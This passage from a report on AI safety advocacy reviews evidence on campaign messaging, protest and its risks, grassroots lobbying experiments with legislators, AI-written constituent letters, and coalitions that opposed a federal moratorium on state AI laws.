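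If the climate group had chosen its email based on opinion alone, it would have picked one that brought in fewer signatures. The same could happen with a message that AI will take the reader's job. Messages about children might avoid this problem because they ask people to protect someone else, and Social Change Lab found that concern for others was associated with action. This is a reasonable guess, but advocates should test it with real petitions before building a campaign on it.

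Which danger campaigners choose to emphasise matters less if talking about one doesn't distract people from another. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about AI's present harms. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that Americans are concerned about both catastrophic and practical risks.

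### A doubtful figure about loss of control

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public interest in AI's risks, supposedly found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If true, this would suggest that years of warnings had backfired.

The figure doesn't match Seismic's publications. For *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A single survey can't show a two-year trend, so the earlier number must come from a different poll. Seismic's announcement of the results includes a 67% figure, but it is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote four months later that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around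 60%, citing a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own.

Even those two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, since one covered Britain and the other averaged five countries. A change in question wording, such as asking people to choose one worry instead of rating several, could also produce a large drop even if opinion hadn't changed.

Other evidence shows no sign of a collapse. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found more worry about AI in general in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports growing awareness of the extinction argument, though from few data points. In an international poll covered by GZERO Media (2026), loss of human control was among the most common fears. Advocates should stop using the 67-to-36 figure, which they don't need to make the case for starting with nearer harms.

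### Choosing the opening message

Message tests usually measure which message moves the most people, but an organiser needs the one that brings in the most lasting members. Suppose a group sends each of two messages to 10,000 people. A message about jobs gets 500 signatures, and 1% of the signers become active members, for a total of five. A message about extinction gets only 200 signatures, but 10% of the signers become active, for a total of 20. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that the existing AI safety community is unusually able to engage with warnings of mortal danger. This is a reason not to expect the same response from the general public, but it also shows that such warnings attract some very committed people.

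A group that wants many signatures quickly should probably open with protecting children or with a local harm. A group looking for its first 20 volunteers could do well to talk about extinction with people who already follow AI. Either group should soon explain what its proposed law would do. Parents who join to protect children from chatbots may feel misled if they discover months later that the campaign is about biological weapons.

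Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over nearer harms will produce testing, audits and whistleblower protection that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that it could instead produce only age limits and parental controls, so what campaigners demand matters as much as the public anger that gives them an opening. In *UK AI Compass Report*, Stone tested five messages about AI policy in Britain and found that the strongest named who was responsible and what should happen. Magee reports two American experiments with letters asking for donations to a health care group. A paragraph about future plans raised more money, but a paragraph about past successes did not. Either detailed evidence or one person's story did better than a general statement of goals. Past successes seem to have made readers doubt that their own contribution would matter, which is a small example of the collective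 action problem Olson described.

### What protest can achieve

Protest gives supporters something to do together and shows other people that they exist. There is good evidence that large protests can affect elections. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on April 15, 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held its first big rallies, with places that stayed dry. Dry places had larger rallies, and Republicans won more votes there in the 2010 elections. Since the weather was due to chance, the rallies probably helped, partly by starting local groups that continued afterwards.

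Protesters' behaviour matters too. Omar Wasow found that in counties near nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Wasow also estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9% towards the Republicans.

Nonviolent disruption has less predictable effects. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial that compared 2,573 people who had just read one of 100 real news articles about protests with 649 who had not. Readers' attitudes to the environment mostly shifted favourably, and the issue became more salient to them. This is better evidence than a poll on whether people like protesters, since people can dislike a roadblock and still think more about its cause. But the trial measured opinion right after people read a single article, and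 the effect may have faded by the next day.

The radical flank effect is how a movement's extreme wing can help its moderate wing by making it look reasonable, or harm it by making the whole movement look dangerous. Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Support for a moderate group rose when people also read about another group using radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

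There is similar evidence from Britain. Insulate Britain became unpopular in 2021 by blocking major roads to demand better home insulation. Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of insulation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Insulate Britain said it had failed, but that more moderate groups gained ground and won policy changes. This is one case chosen after the fact, and energy prices were also rising at the time, so the protests may deserve only part of the credit.

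In such cases people could tell the moderates from the radicals. That condition may not hold for AI protest groups, which are small, new and similarly named.

### PauseAI and the damage from violence

PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems and forbids its members to break the law. Its protests have been small, and the largest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. The following month, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

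Critics compare these numbers with local campaigns against data centres. A petition against one project in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march. The petitioners also had a specific project to stop, while the San Francisco marchers asked each AI company to commit to pausing if all the others did. A week later, the marchers could not tell whether they had made any difference.

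A few activists have tried to apply more pressure. Michaël Trazzi thought a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. In 2025 he spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, but the company did not stop its work.

Violence by individuals is a much greater danger to these groups. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist, said to be a senior member of the protest group Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in. He had reportedly written online about AI's existential risks and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI said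 it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Support for regulation seems to have survived the attack, and was still high in Quinnipiac's September poll. But news reports of the attack linked PauseAI's name with attempted arson, and a moderate group gains nothing from the contrast with an attacker if readers think the attacker was a member. A cautious official or church leader may now hesitate to meet any group that talks about extinction.

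Careless language carries the same risk. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling a podcast audience that people should march on AI companies' offices and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

Anton Leicht, who doubts that existing groups could spend a large influx of donations well, sees such incidents as one reason not to build a popular AI safety movement at all. Leicht argues that the cause's main assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a movement could waste both. In Leicht's view, protesters who look like cranks would discredit serious organisations, and demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, would make bad laws.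 Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, similarly expects passionate people who understand AI poorly to overwhelm any alliance.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape the result. Transformer adds that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than attacking executives, and notes that decades of climate activism led to little violence against oil executives.

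Leicht's warning applies most to open online groups and mass protests, whose organisers barely know who is taking part. PauseAI could condemn the man arrested in April, but it had little chance to get to know him through a public forum. Local leaders who talk to every member of their group are more likely to notice someone who is becoming dangerous, and to explain the law they want well enough that members don't reduce it to a slogan. That kind of group grows slowly, which is a serious drawback if the most important laws will pass or fail in the next year or two.

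### Whom to ask, and for what

The best people for a new local group to approach first are those who worry about AI and have recently done something political, even on another subject. Seismic used answers to 15 questions to divide its respondents into 20 groups, and identified five as concerned and ready to act. One of them, the "World Guardians", represents an estimated 31 million people in the five countries. Its members vote, sign petitions and mostly want more AI regulation. Organisers can't look up who belongs to this group, but lists of people who signed a petition or came to a meeting about a data centre are easier to find and probably nearly as useful.

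The best person to recruit a supporter is someone they already know. The next best is a local stranger with a similar background who can explain why they got involved. Republicans should hear from other Republicans. In an experiment on a false rumour about Barack Obama's health care law, Adam Berinsky found that support for the law was 48% among people who read a correction from a Republican and 37% among those who read one from a Democrat. The Republican was more convincing because he had no obvious reason to defend a Democratic law.

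The first request should be small, real and visible to others, such as signing a public letter to a state legislator about a named bill. Within a few days, someone should phone the new supporter, ask why they signed, write down the answer, and invite them and a friend to a meeting. Han's results suggest using that answer in the next request. A group can learn which invitation works by varying it at random. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes Extinction Rebellion doing this with Facebook advertisements for local events, comparing urgent instructions with polite requests.

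A group can judge whether these efforts are working by counting the people its existing members recruit each month and subtracting the members who leave. This is a better measure than total signatures, which can only go up. If a group has 100 active members and loses five a month, its members must recruit five new people a month, or one each every 20 months, to maintain its size without paid recruiters. If they recruit only two, the group will shrink by three members a month without paid recruiters, even if its latest petition was its biggest ever.

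## Pressing legislators: what field experiments show about letters, calls and meetings

Advocacy groups usually press legislators through grassroots lobbying, which means getting ordinary constituents to write to, call or visit their representatives. Political scientists have tested this in a handful of experiments on real legislators. Small numbers of messages seem to have changed votes in two state legislatures, but no experiment has shown the same in Congress.

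### Why a letter could change a vote

A legislator can learn from a letter which side a constituent takes and, less directly, how much that person cares. American legislators systematically misjudge their constituents' views, according to research by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron cited in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues. These errors were associated with disproportionate contact from Republican supporters. Alexander Furnas, whose work the Niskanen Center discusses, finds that officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimate how much the public agrees with them. A legislator who dislikes AI rules may therefore sincerely believe that constituents do too.

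For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in summer 2008. They then sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

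The size of that effect is uncertain. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the data in 2014, allowing for legislators who shared the results with like-minded colleagues, and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large. He later found a coding error. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) reports the corrected analysis. Its best estimate is that receiving the results lowered a legislator's support for the bill by 25 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. The correction doesn't refute Butler and Nickerson, who asked a different question and did not model sharing between offices, but it shows how little we can learn from one state legislature.

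Legislators also have to look at the information. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only about one in nine opened it, and those who did were no better at judging local opinion afterwards. A single figure about an upcoming vote is probably harder to ignore than a website covering many issues.

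On AI, the second kind of information may matter more. Any legislator can read that about 80% of voters want guardrails, but the polls don't measure how many of those voters would do anything about it. A letter is evidence of salience because it takes effort. Someone who spends an hour writing one probably cares about the subject, and may remember the vote and tell other people about it.

### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

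In 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published the first experiment on how grassroots lobbying affects legislators' votes. According to Magee, Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The experiment covered 120 of the state's 424 legislators, and the coalition's supporters emailed a random subset of them. Michael Dickens, in *Writing Your Representatives*, reports an average of just three emails per legislator. Bergan told MSUToday's *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

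That is a large effect for three emails, and the true effect may well be smaller. If the experiment had two groups of 60 and the votes were close, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points.

The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. They first grouped legislators by party, past votes on bullying and other characteristics so that those assigned different numbers of calls would be alike. Being assigned any calls raised a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

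Making more calls did not increase the effect. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most subjects that a handful of calls is enough. The effect also didn't detectably depend on a legislator's party, gender or margin of victory, but with only 148 legislators, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

A consulting firm prompted the calls, though they may have sounded spontaneous. It rang constituents, told them about a Michigan boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. It then connected anyone who agreed directly to the legislator's office. The callers were real constituents giving their own opinion, but some had probably not heard of the bill until the firm rang. The method comes close to astroturfing, where an organised interest creates and pays for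 a campaign but presents it as spontaneous public feeling. An AI safety group could copy it cheaply, but a legislator who learned where the calls came from might discount later ones.

Some further evidence suggests that the caller matters. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some sign that calls from constituents did.

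### Why Congress may respond differently

New Hampshire's House has 400 members for a state of 1.4 million people, so three emails can be a noticeable share of what a member hears about a bill. The table lists population per seat to show how unusual that ratio is.

| Chamber | People per seat, roughly |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire House | 3,500 |
| Michigan House | 91,000 |
| New York Assembly | 130,000 |
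| California Assembly | 490,000 |
| US House of Representatives | 780,000 |
| California Senate | 980,000 |

A California state senator represents more people than a member of Congress does. The laws that matter most to AI safety so far come from large states, so an organiser can't assume that a result from a small state's legislature applies there. New York's Assembly is much closer to the Michigan case in district size.

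Dickens cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member of Congress in 2013 and thinks it may now be around 3,000. Twenty-two calls over two weeks would be about 1% of all contacts at the 2013 rate and about 0.4% at 3,000 a week.

The effect of contacting legislators depends as much on the subject of the bill as on the size of the district. Bullying got little media coverage, and few other groups were campaigning on it. The parties had no settled positions, although some Republicans opposed the bill because they thought it would promote gay rights. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-known and polarising issues. A member of Congress deciding on a federal AI bill in 2026 hears from party leaders, the White House, AI companies and super PACs, and may already have a public position to defend.

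The experiments are therefore a better guide to lawmaking on details that get little public attention. Few constituents write to a state legislator about whether companies should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, so twenty thoughtful letters on that point might be the only ones the office receives.

### Dickens's estimate of the cost of one vote

Dickens estimated how many messages it takes, on average, to change the outcome of one vote, and got a median of 17,000 for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress.

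Dickens's calculation starts with the effect of one message on one legislator, using a more cautious figure than the two experiments would give. It then accounts for the number of legislators and how often a small shift in the vote would reverse a result. Dickens estimated that frequency from congressional records by counting how many outcomes would have changed if the vote had moved by a given number of percentage points.

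A simplified calculation for Michigan combines these inputs. Suppose one message raises a legislator's chance of voting yes by half a percentage point, roughly the 12 points from the experiment divided by 22 calls. One legislator casts 1/148 of the votes, so the message shifts the expected result by 0.5 / 148, or about 0.0034 points. Suppose also that a one-point shift would reverse 2% of outcomes, a figure invented for this example. One message then has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of changing the outcome (0.0034 × 0.02).

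Dickens extended the Michigan estimate to Congress by scaling it up by population and then doubling it, because Congress attracts more attention. The published median for Congress is about 130 times the one for Michigan, so without the doubling, population accounts for a factor of 65. That implies a starting state of a little over 5 million people, but Michigan has 10 million. Using Michigan's actual population would give about 17,000 × 34 × 2, or 1.2 million messages, so the published figure for Congress may be nearly twice what the stated method implies.

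That discrepancy is small beside the uncertainty Dickens reports. The 90% range runs from 6,200 to 130,000 messages in Michigan and from 810,000 to 17 million in Congress. Dickens also priced the volunteers' time, which works out to about $26 a message. At that rate, the median cost of changing one outcome is $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress, where the range is $4 million to $500 million.

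Dickens's model depends most on the assumption that every message has about the same effect. The Michigan experiment is evidence against this, since 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Dividing the 12-point effect by 65 instead of 22 would triple the number of messages needed. If the first call produced the whole effect, a campaign would need only one per legislator. Dickens accepts that nobody could secure an outcome just by sending millions of letters, and treats the model as valid only for campaigns of normal size. For those campaigns, it estimates that about 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress.

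But if legislators respond mainly because they had heard from nobody else on the issue, letters may have no effect on an office that already gets thousands of messages. In that case, no number of similar letters to Congress would be enough, whether the campaign cost $58 million or $500 million. The cost range reflects uncertainty about the size of the inputs, so it deserves much less weight from a reader who doubts that the Michigan result carries over at all.

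Passing a law also takes more than changing the outcome of one vote. Dickens is inclined to think a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would be worth paying $58 million for. A federal bill needs a committee to take it up, a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Letters might help at several of these stages, but the experiments measured only how legislators voted once a bill was in front of them.

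The estimate is more persuasive as advice to an individual, because someone who spends half an hour writing to a legislator about a state bill is unusually likely to be one of the few who do.

### Getting supporters to write

A campaign can produce letters quickly if it has a list of supporters. In July 2019 the People's Vote, which wanted a second Brexit referendum, ran an experiment with 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed one. A random fifth of the supporters got no email. The rest got one of four emails with a link to an online tool for writing to their MP.

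Within three days, about 3.4% of those emailed had used the tool, compared with 0.1% of those not emailed. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues estimate that the emails produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, an average of fewer than ten each. They found no drop in traffic to Britain's most popular independent site for contacting MPs, so most of these messages were probably new rather than diverted from that site.

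Two of the emails told supporters that their MP had not supported a second referendum. This should have been news to many of them, since more than a third of Britons in another survey said they did not know their MP's position on Brexit. The information made no difference on average, but it made past donors more likely to write. Warning that time was short had no effect on either group. An AI safety group could reasonably tell its committed members how their legislator voted and send everyone else a plain request.

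The experiment did not measure whether any MP's vote changed, and Britain left the European Union in January 2020 without a second referendum. Supporters were more likely to respond to the email in places where Brexit was more popular. That may help a minority make itself heard, but an MP who relied on constituents' messages to gauge local opinion would have misjudged it.

### Form letters and letters written by AI

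The tool made writing easy, and recipients learn less from a message that took little effort to send. Suppose a district has 20 people who care deeply about an AI bill and 1,000 who mildly favour it. If a letter takes an hour, perhaps ten of the committed people write and nobody else does, so every letter comes from someone whose vote may depend on the bill. If it takes one click, all 20 write, along with 200 of the others. The legislator's office gets 22 times as many messages, but only one in eleven comes from a committed supporter.

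Legislators seem to make this adjustment. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, argues that they now judge messages by trust rather than volume. In the survey, a larger number of messages had no effect on legislators' responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones, presumably because a flood of mail about a little-known bill looks organised.

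New Hampshire, where three emails once seemed to influence legislators' votes, now lets people register an opinion on a bill online. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* reports that about a quarter of public hearings drew fewer than ten of these opinions and 3% drew more than 1,000. Citizens Count staff had heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard these opinions. One representative introduced a bill requiring committees to report how public comments influenced their recommendations, but the House killed it.

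In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, which Dickens summarises, most of the senior congressional staff surveyed said form messages had at least some influence. They ranked visits from constituents highest, then individual messages, then lobbyists, then form messages. Staff have an obvious reason to say that they listen to voters more than to lobbyists, so the position of lobbyists in this ranking is less believable than the order of the other three.

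AI removes the easiest way to tell a personal letter from a form letter, because a campaign can now generate thousands of letters that each mention a different job, town and worry, even if the supposed writers spend no time on them. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent roughly 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. The response rate for the GPT-3 emails was less than two percentage points lower. Many offices answer everything, and a reply doesn't show how a legislator will vote, but staff evidently couldn't pick out the machine-written emails, and current models write much better.

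In the short run this helps whoever sends the most letters, but it will hurt people who write their own if staff come to suspect every well-written email. In the invented district, the ten committed writers would compete with a thousand letters that look just as sincere, and the office would have little reason to read any of them. AI companies and their allies can generate letters as easily as safety groups can, so neither side would gain much.

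Other signs of effort will lose value too. Citing research is still good advice, but a chatbot can do it in seconds. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan asked local policymakers to judge an email about the minimum wage. MSUToday reports that policymakers rated writers who disagreed with them lower on all five measures, including sincerity and understanding of the issue. They were more likely to think the writer understood the subject if the email summarised and cited a study, which worked better than claiming to have read a lot about it.

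Meeting in person still takes a constituent effort. Someone who visits a district office, gives an address and answers a staffer's questions has clearly spent an afternoon on the subject. Relying on visits also lets an AI safety group avoid using chatbots, which can damage its reputation with people worried about AI.

How specific the request is also matters. The New Hampshire and Michigan campaigns each asked for support on particular legislation. Dickens looked for similar opportunities on AI and found a form letter from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. The letter expressed general concern about extinction risk, which a legislator can agree with without having to do anything.

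### Who gets a meeting

Constituents get some priority when they ask for a meeting. Michelle Chin and colleagues asked 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff to fill in a mock diary, and the staff favoured constituents but not representatives of political action committees. A later study with 96 staff had a similar result. In both studies, however, the staff knew a researcher was watching.

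In *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Kalla and Broockman tested how congressional offices responded to real meeting requests. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen local members who wanted a bill banning a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. The emails called them "local campaign donors" in a random third of the requests and "local constituents" in the rest.

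| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents, % | Described as donors, % |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Any senior official | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| Anyone at all | 43.4 | 48.5 |

Groups described as donors and groups described as constituents were about equally likely to get a meeting, but the donor groups met more powerful people. The gap in access to chiefs of staff and other senior officials is unlikely to be due to chance, though the numbers are small. The percentages work out to eight donor groups meeting a chief of staff or a member of Congress, compared with three constituent groups. The gap for members of Congress alone was less certain (*p* = 0.07).

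Kalla and Broockman measured access but not its effects. They also couldn't tell why the offices responded as they did. Staff may have hoped for donations, but they may also have assumed that donors knew more about policy or spoke for the party's activists. The result gives AI company employees a reason to mention their donations when they ask for a meeting. A local group whose members can't afford to give should expect to meet a junior assistant.

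Some constituents are at a disadvantage before they make any argument. Daniel Butler and David Broockman emailed 4,859 state legislators in 44 states asking for help with registering to vote, signing each email either Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson. Magee reports that 60.5% replied to Jake Mueller, a name people tend to read as white, and 55.3% to DeShawn Jackson, which they tend to read as Black.

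### Four tests of lobbyists

Even meeting a legislator may not change their vote. Between 2016 and 2018, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and did not find in any of them that lobbying increased support for a bill. Two of the lobbyists were professionals, and the third was a volunteer, a disabled veteran who had been a legislative intern.

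The veteran's experiment is the most informative. He briefed 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in person, each on four of 16 bills. They co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he had explained, compared with 16.3% without a briefing. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 1.2 points lower with a briefing, and the data rule out an increase of more than about three points.

A staff member who worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information, and they co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust such information more when it doesn't come from a lobbyist. This is plausible, and an earlier experiment with the same staff member also suggests it. But by chance, two popular bills were assigned mostly to him. Adjusting for this reduces his estimated effect from about ten percentage points to four, with a margin of error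 of six, so the experiment by itself doesn't establish that he persuaded anyone.

The other three experiments tested emails about funding for higher education and measured whether legislators tweeted their support. In two of them, every legislator was asked to tweet and only some also got a page of research, so the comparison measures the effect of the research, not the request. In the third, no legislator in either group tweeted. These are fairly weak tests of what a professional lobbyist does over years of acquaintance with legislators.

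They also came late, when the bills were already written. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims get more done, by giving them information, political intelligence and labour, rather than trying to change anyone's mind. On this view, an experiment that sends a lobbyist to randomly chosen legislators would miss most of lobbying's effect, because real lobbyists choose whom to help. The sponsors of SB 53 worked in roughly this way with Scott Wiener, who already wanted an AI safety law.

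A more general reason to doubt that any one tactic is very powerful is that party leaders, donors, journalists, lobbyists and constituents all press the same legislator, and they cannot all have large, independent effects on the same vote. Camp and colleagues point out that legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time. The same doubt applies to the 12- and 20-point effects from Michigan and New Hampshire and to the effects of lobbying.

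Longer campaigns can achieve what a single contact does not. Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues randomly assigned 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin either to have organisers campaign against the sale of alcohol to young people or to have no organisers. Over two and a half years, the organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents. According to Magee, police, alcohol sellers and event sponsors changed their practices as a result. Fifteen communities are a small sample, and local sellers are easier to influence than Congress, but this is one of the few experiments to test organising itself rather than a single message.

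### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI has made direct meetings its main method in Britain. Its staff meet members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, explain the risks of advanced AI, and ask them to sign a public statement. Signatories declare that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and call on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. One policy adviser reported briefing more than 70 legislators between late 2024 and May 2025, usually with one colleague. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

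This is an impressive number of signatures for such a small team. The method also suits a subject like AI risk, because few legislators have had an expert explain it to them, and a meeting lets them ask the questions that would otherwise stop them from supporting anything.

In July 2024 the British government promised to seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models. The campaign can't take credit for that promise, because most of the briefings came later. Despite the signatures, the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Some signatories sit in the House of Lords, which can amend and delay bills but does not choose the government's programme.

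Signing also takes little effort for a legislator, much as clicking on a form letter does for a constituent. It doesn't commit the legislator to a definition of a powerful system, a penalty or a date. A signatory who asks a minister about the missing bill has done a little more, and one who votes for an amendment against the party's instructions has done a great deal more. Advocates should count these acts separately, because a list of names can grow without anyone on it doing more than signing.

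The signatures also don't show how many legislators the meetings persuaded. Legislators who accept an invitation from ControlAI are probably more worried about AI than those who ignore it, and some might have signed after a short email. With little extra effort, the group could measure the effect of its invitations. It could take the legislators it has not yet approached and invite a randomly chosen half this year and the rest next year. Before inviting the second half, it could compare how many in each half sign, ask questions in Parliament and vote for binding rules.

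## Joining groups that want regulation for different reasons

AI safety groups are too small to win most fights in Congress alone, and most of their possible allies worry about something other than catastrophe. Parents want safer chatbots, unions want to protect jobs, and some conservative Christians think AI companies are trying to build a god. In July 2025 groups as different as these defeated a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws, but it is much less clear whether they could pass a law together.

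### What allies have to agree on

In the 1980s the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy conflicts that last a decade or more. An advocacy coalition consists of organisations and individuals who share some policy beliefs and coordinate over years to change policy. Its members can include legislators, officials and researchers as well as pressure groups. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, divides their beliefs into three levels:

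- *Deep core beliefs* concern human nature, the importance of liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely change them.
- *Policy core beliefs* apply to a whole policy area, such as AI. "Companies can't be trusted to test their own models" would be one.
- *Secondary beliefs* concern details, such as how soon a company has to report an incident.

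Allies need to share policy core beliefs but can differ on deeper ones. For example, a conservative who usually prefers markets may still want the government to control water pollution. Opponents can also agree on specific measures. Around Lake Tahoe, people who want to develop the land and people who want to preserve it might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

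Allies who agree on a policy may still disagree about the problem. In California, recreational and commercial fishers allied against marine protected areas, but they blamed different causes for the decline that the areas were meant to stop, and they tended to coordinate separately. Critics of AI companies are similarly divided. The investor Roger McNamee, a fierce critic of the industry, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that a system applying statistics to stored data could not pose an existential risk.

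Coalitions also have to overcome Olson's collective action problem. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith suggested that cooperation takes little effort among people who trust one another, and that allies can watch what the others do and adjust. They also described a "devil shift", in which people remember defeats better than victories and see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. This makes allies seem more necessary. When Sabatier wrote, nobody had tested these explanations.

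The framework fits old disputes better than new ones. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed 106 organisations involved in three fairly new Swiss issues: fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance. Organisations with similar policy core beliefs often disagreed about specific measures. The four organisations that opposed a fracking ban had no distinctive core beliefs in common, yet they exchanged information across 58% of the possible links among them, compared with 30% among the other 18.

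That is seven links out of twelve, and two of the four were federal offices that might have talked to each other anyway. Still, it is some evidence that groups can come together over a particular measure on a new subject before they share a general view. Such alliances, which political scientists call "coalitions of convenience", may not outlast the measure.

### The groups that want AI regulated

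The table is a rough guide, and individual organisations within each group differ.

| Group | Main worry | Usual request | Overlap with AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Weapons, loss of control | Testing, audits, incident reports | Complete |
| Critics of present harms | Discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions | Audits, disclosure, liability | Large |
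| Parents | Chatbots and fake images that hurt children | Safety rules for products that children use | Small |
| Unions | Lost jobs, automated management | Limits on replacing workers | Small |
| Artists | Copies of their work, voice or face | Consent and payment | Small |
| Religious bodies | Human dignity, idolatry, children | Often only caution | Varies |
| Populist conservatives | The power of technology companies, jobs, children | State laws, and lately testing | Growing |
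| Opponents of data centres | Bills, water, noise | Refusal of a permit | Almost none |

Among the groups that want AI regulation, catastrophic-risk advocates and critics of present harms ask for the most similar policies, but for years they treated each other as rivals. Some critics called the focus on extinction a distraction from the harm companies were already doing, and some catastrophic-risk advocates thought that harm trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argued that the quarrel was leaving technology lobbyists with less opposition. They listed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons: more expertise in government, better ways of measuring what AI systems can do, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear liability for harm.

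### How the moratorium lost

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also backed it. Supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states.

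Few people noticed the provision at first. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known it was there. But 43 states had enacted 131 AI laws since 2016, according to Stanford research cited in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), so a great many people had a law to lose. They wanted different things:

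- Children's and youth groups wanted to keep child-safety laws. Common Sense Media (2025), Encode and two others led 77 organisations in a letter to Congress that May.
- Seventeen Republican governors wanted states to keep their power to protect their citizens, and 40 state attorneys general wanted to go on enforcing laws already in force.
- The conservative Heritage Foundation wanted states to be able to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses".
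- Civil rights groups wanted people to have a remedy if an automated system denied them health care.
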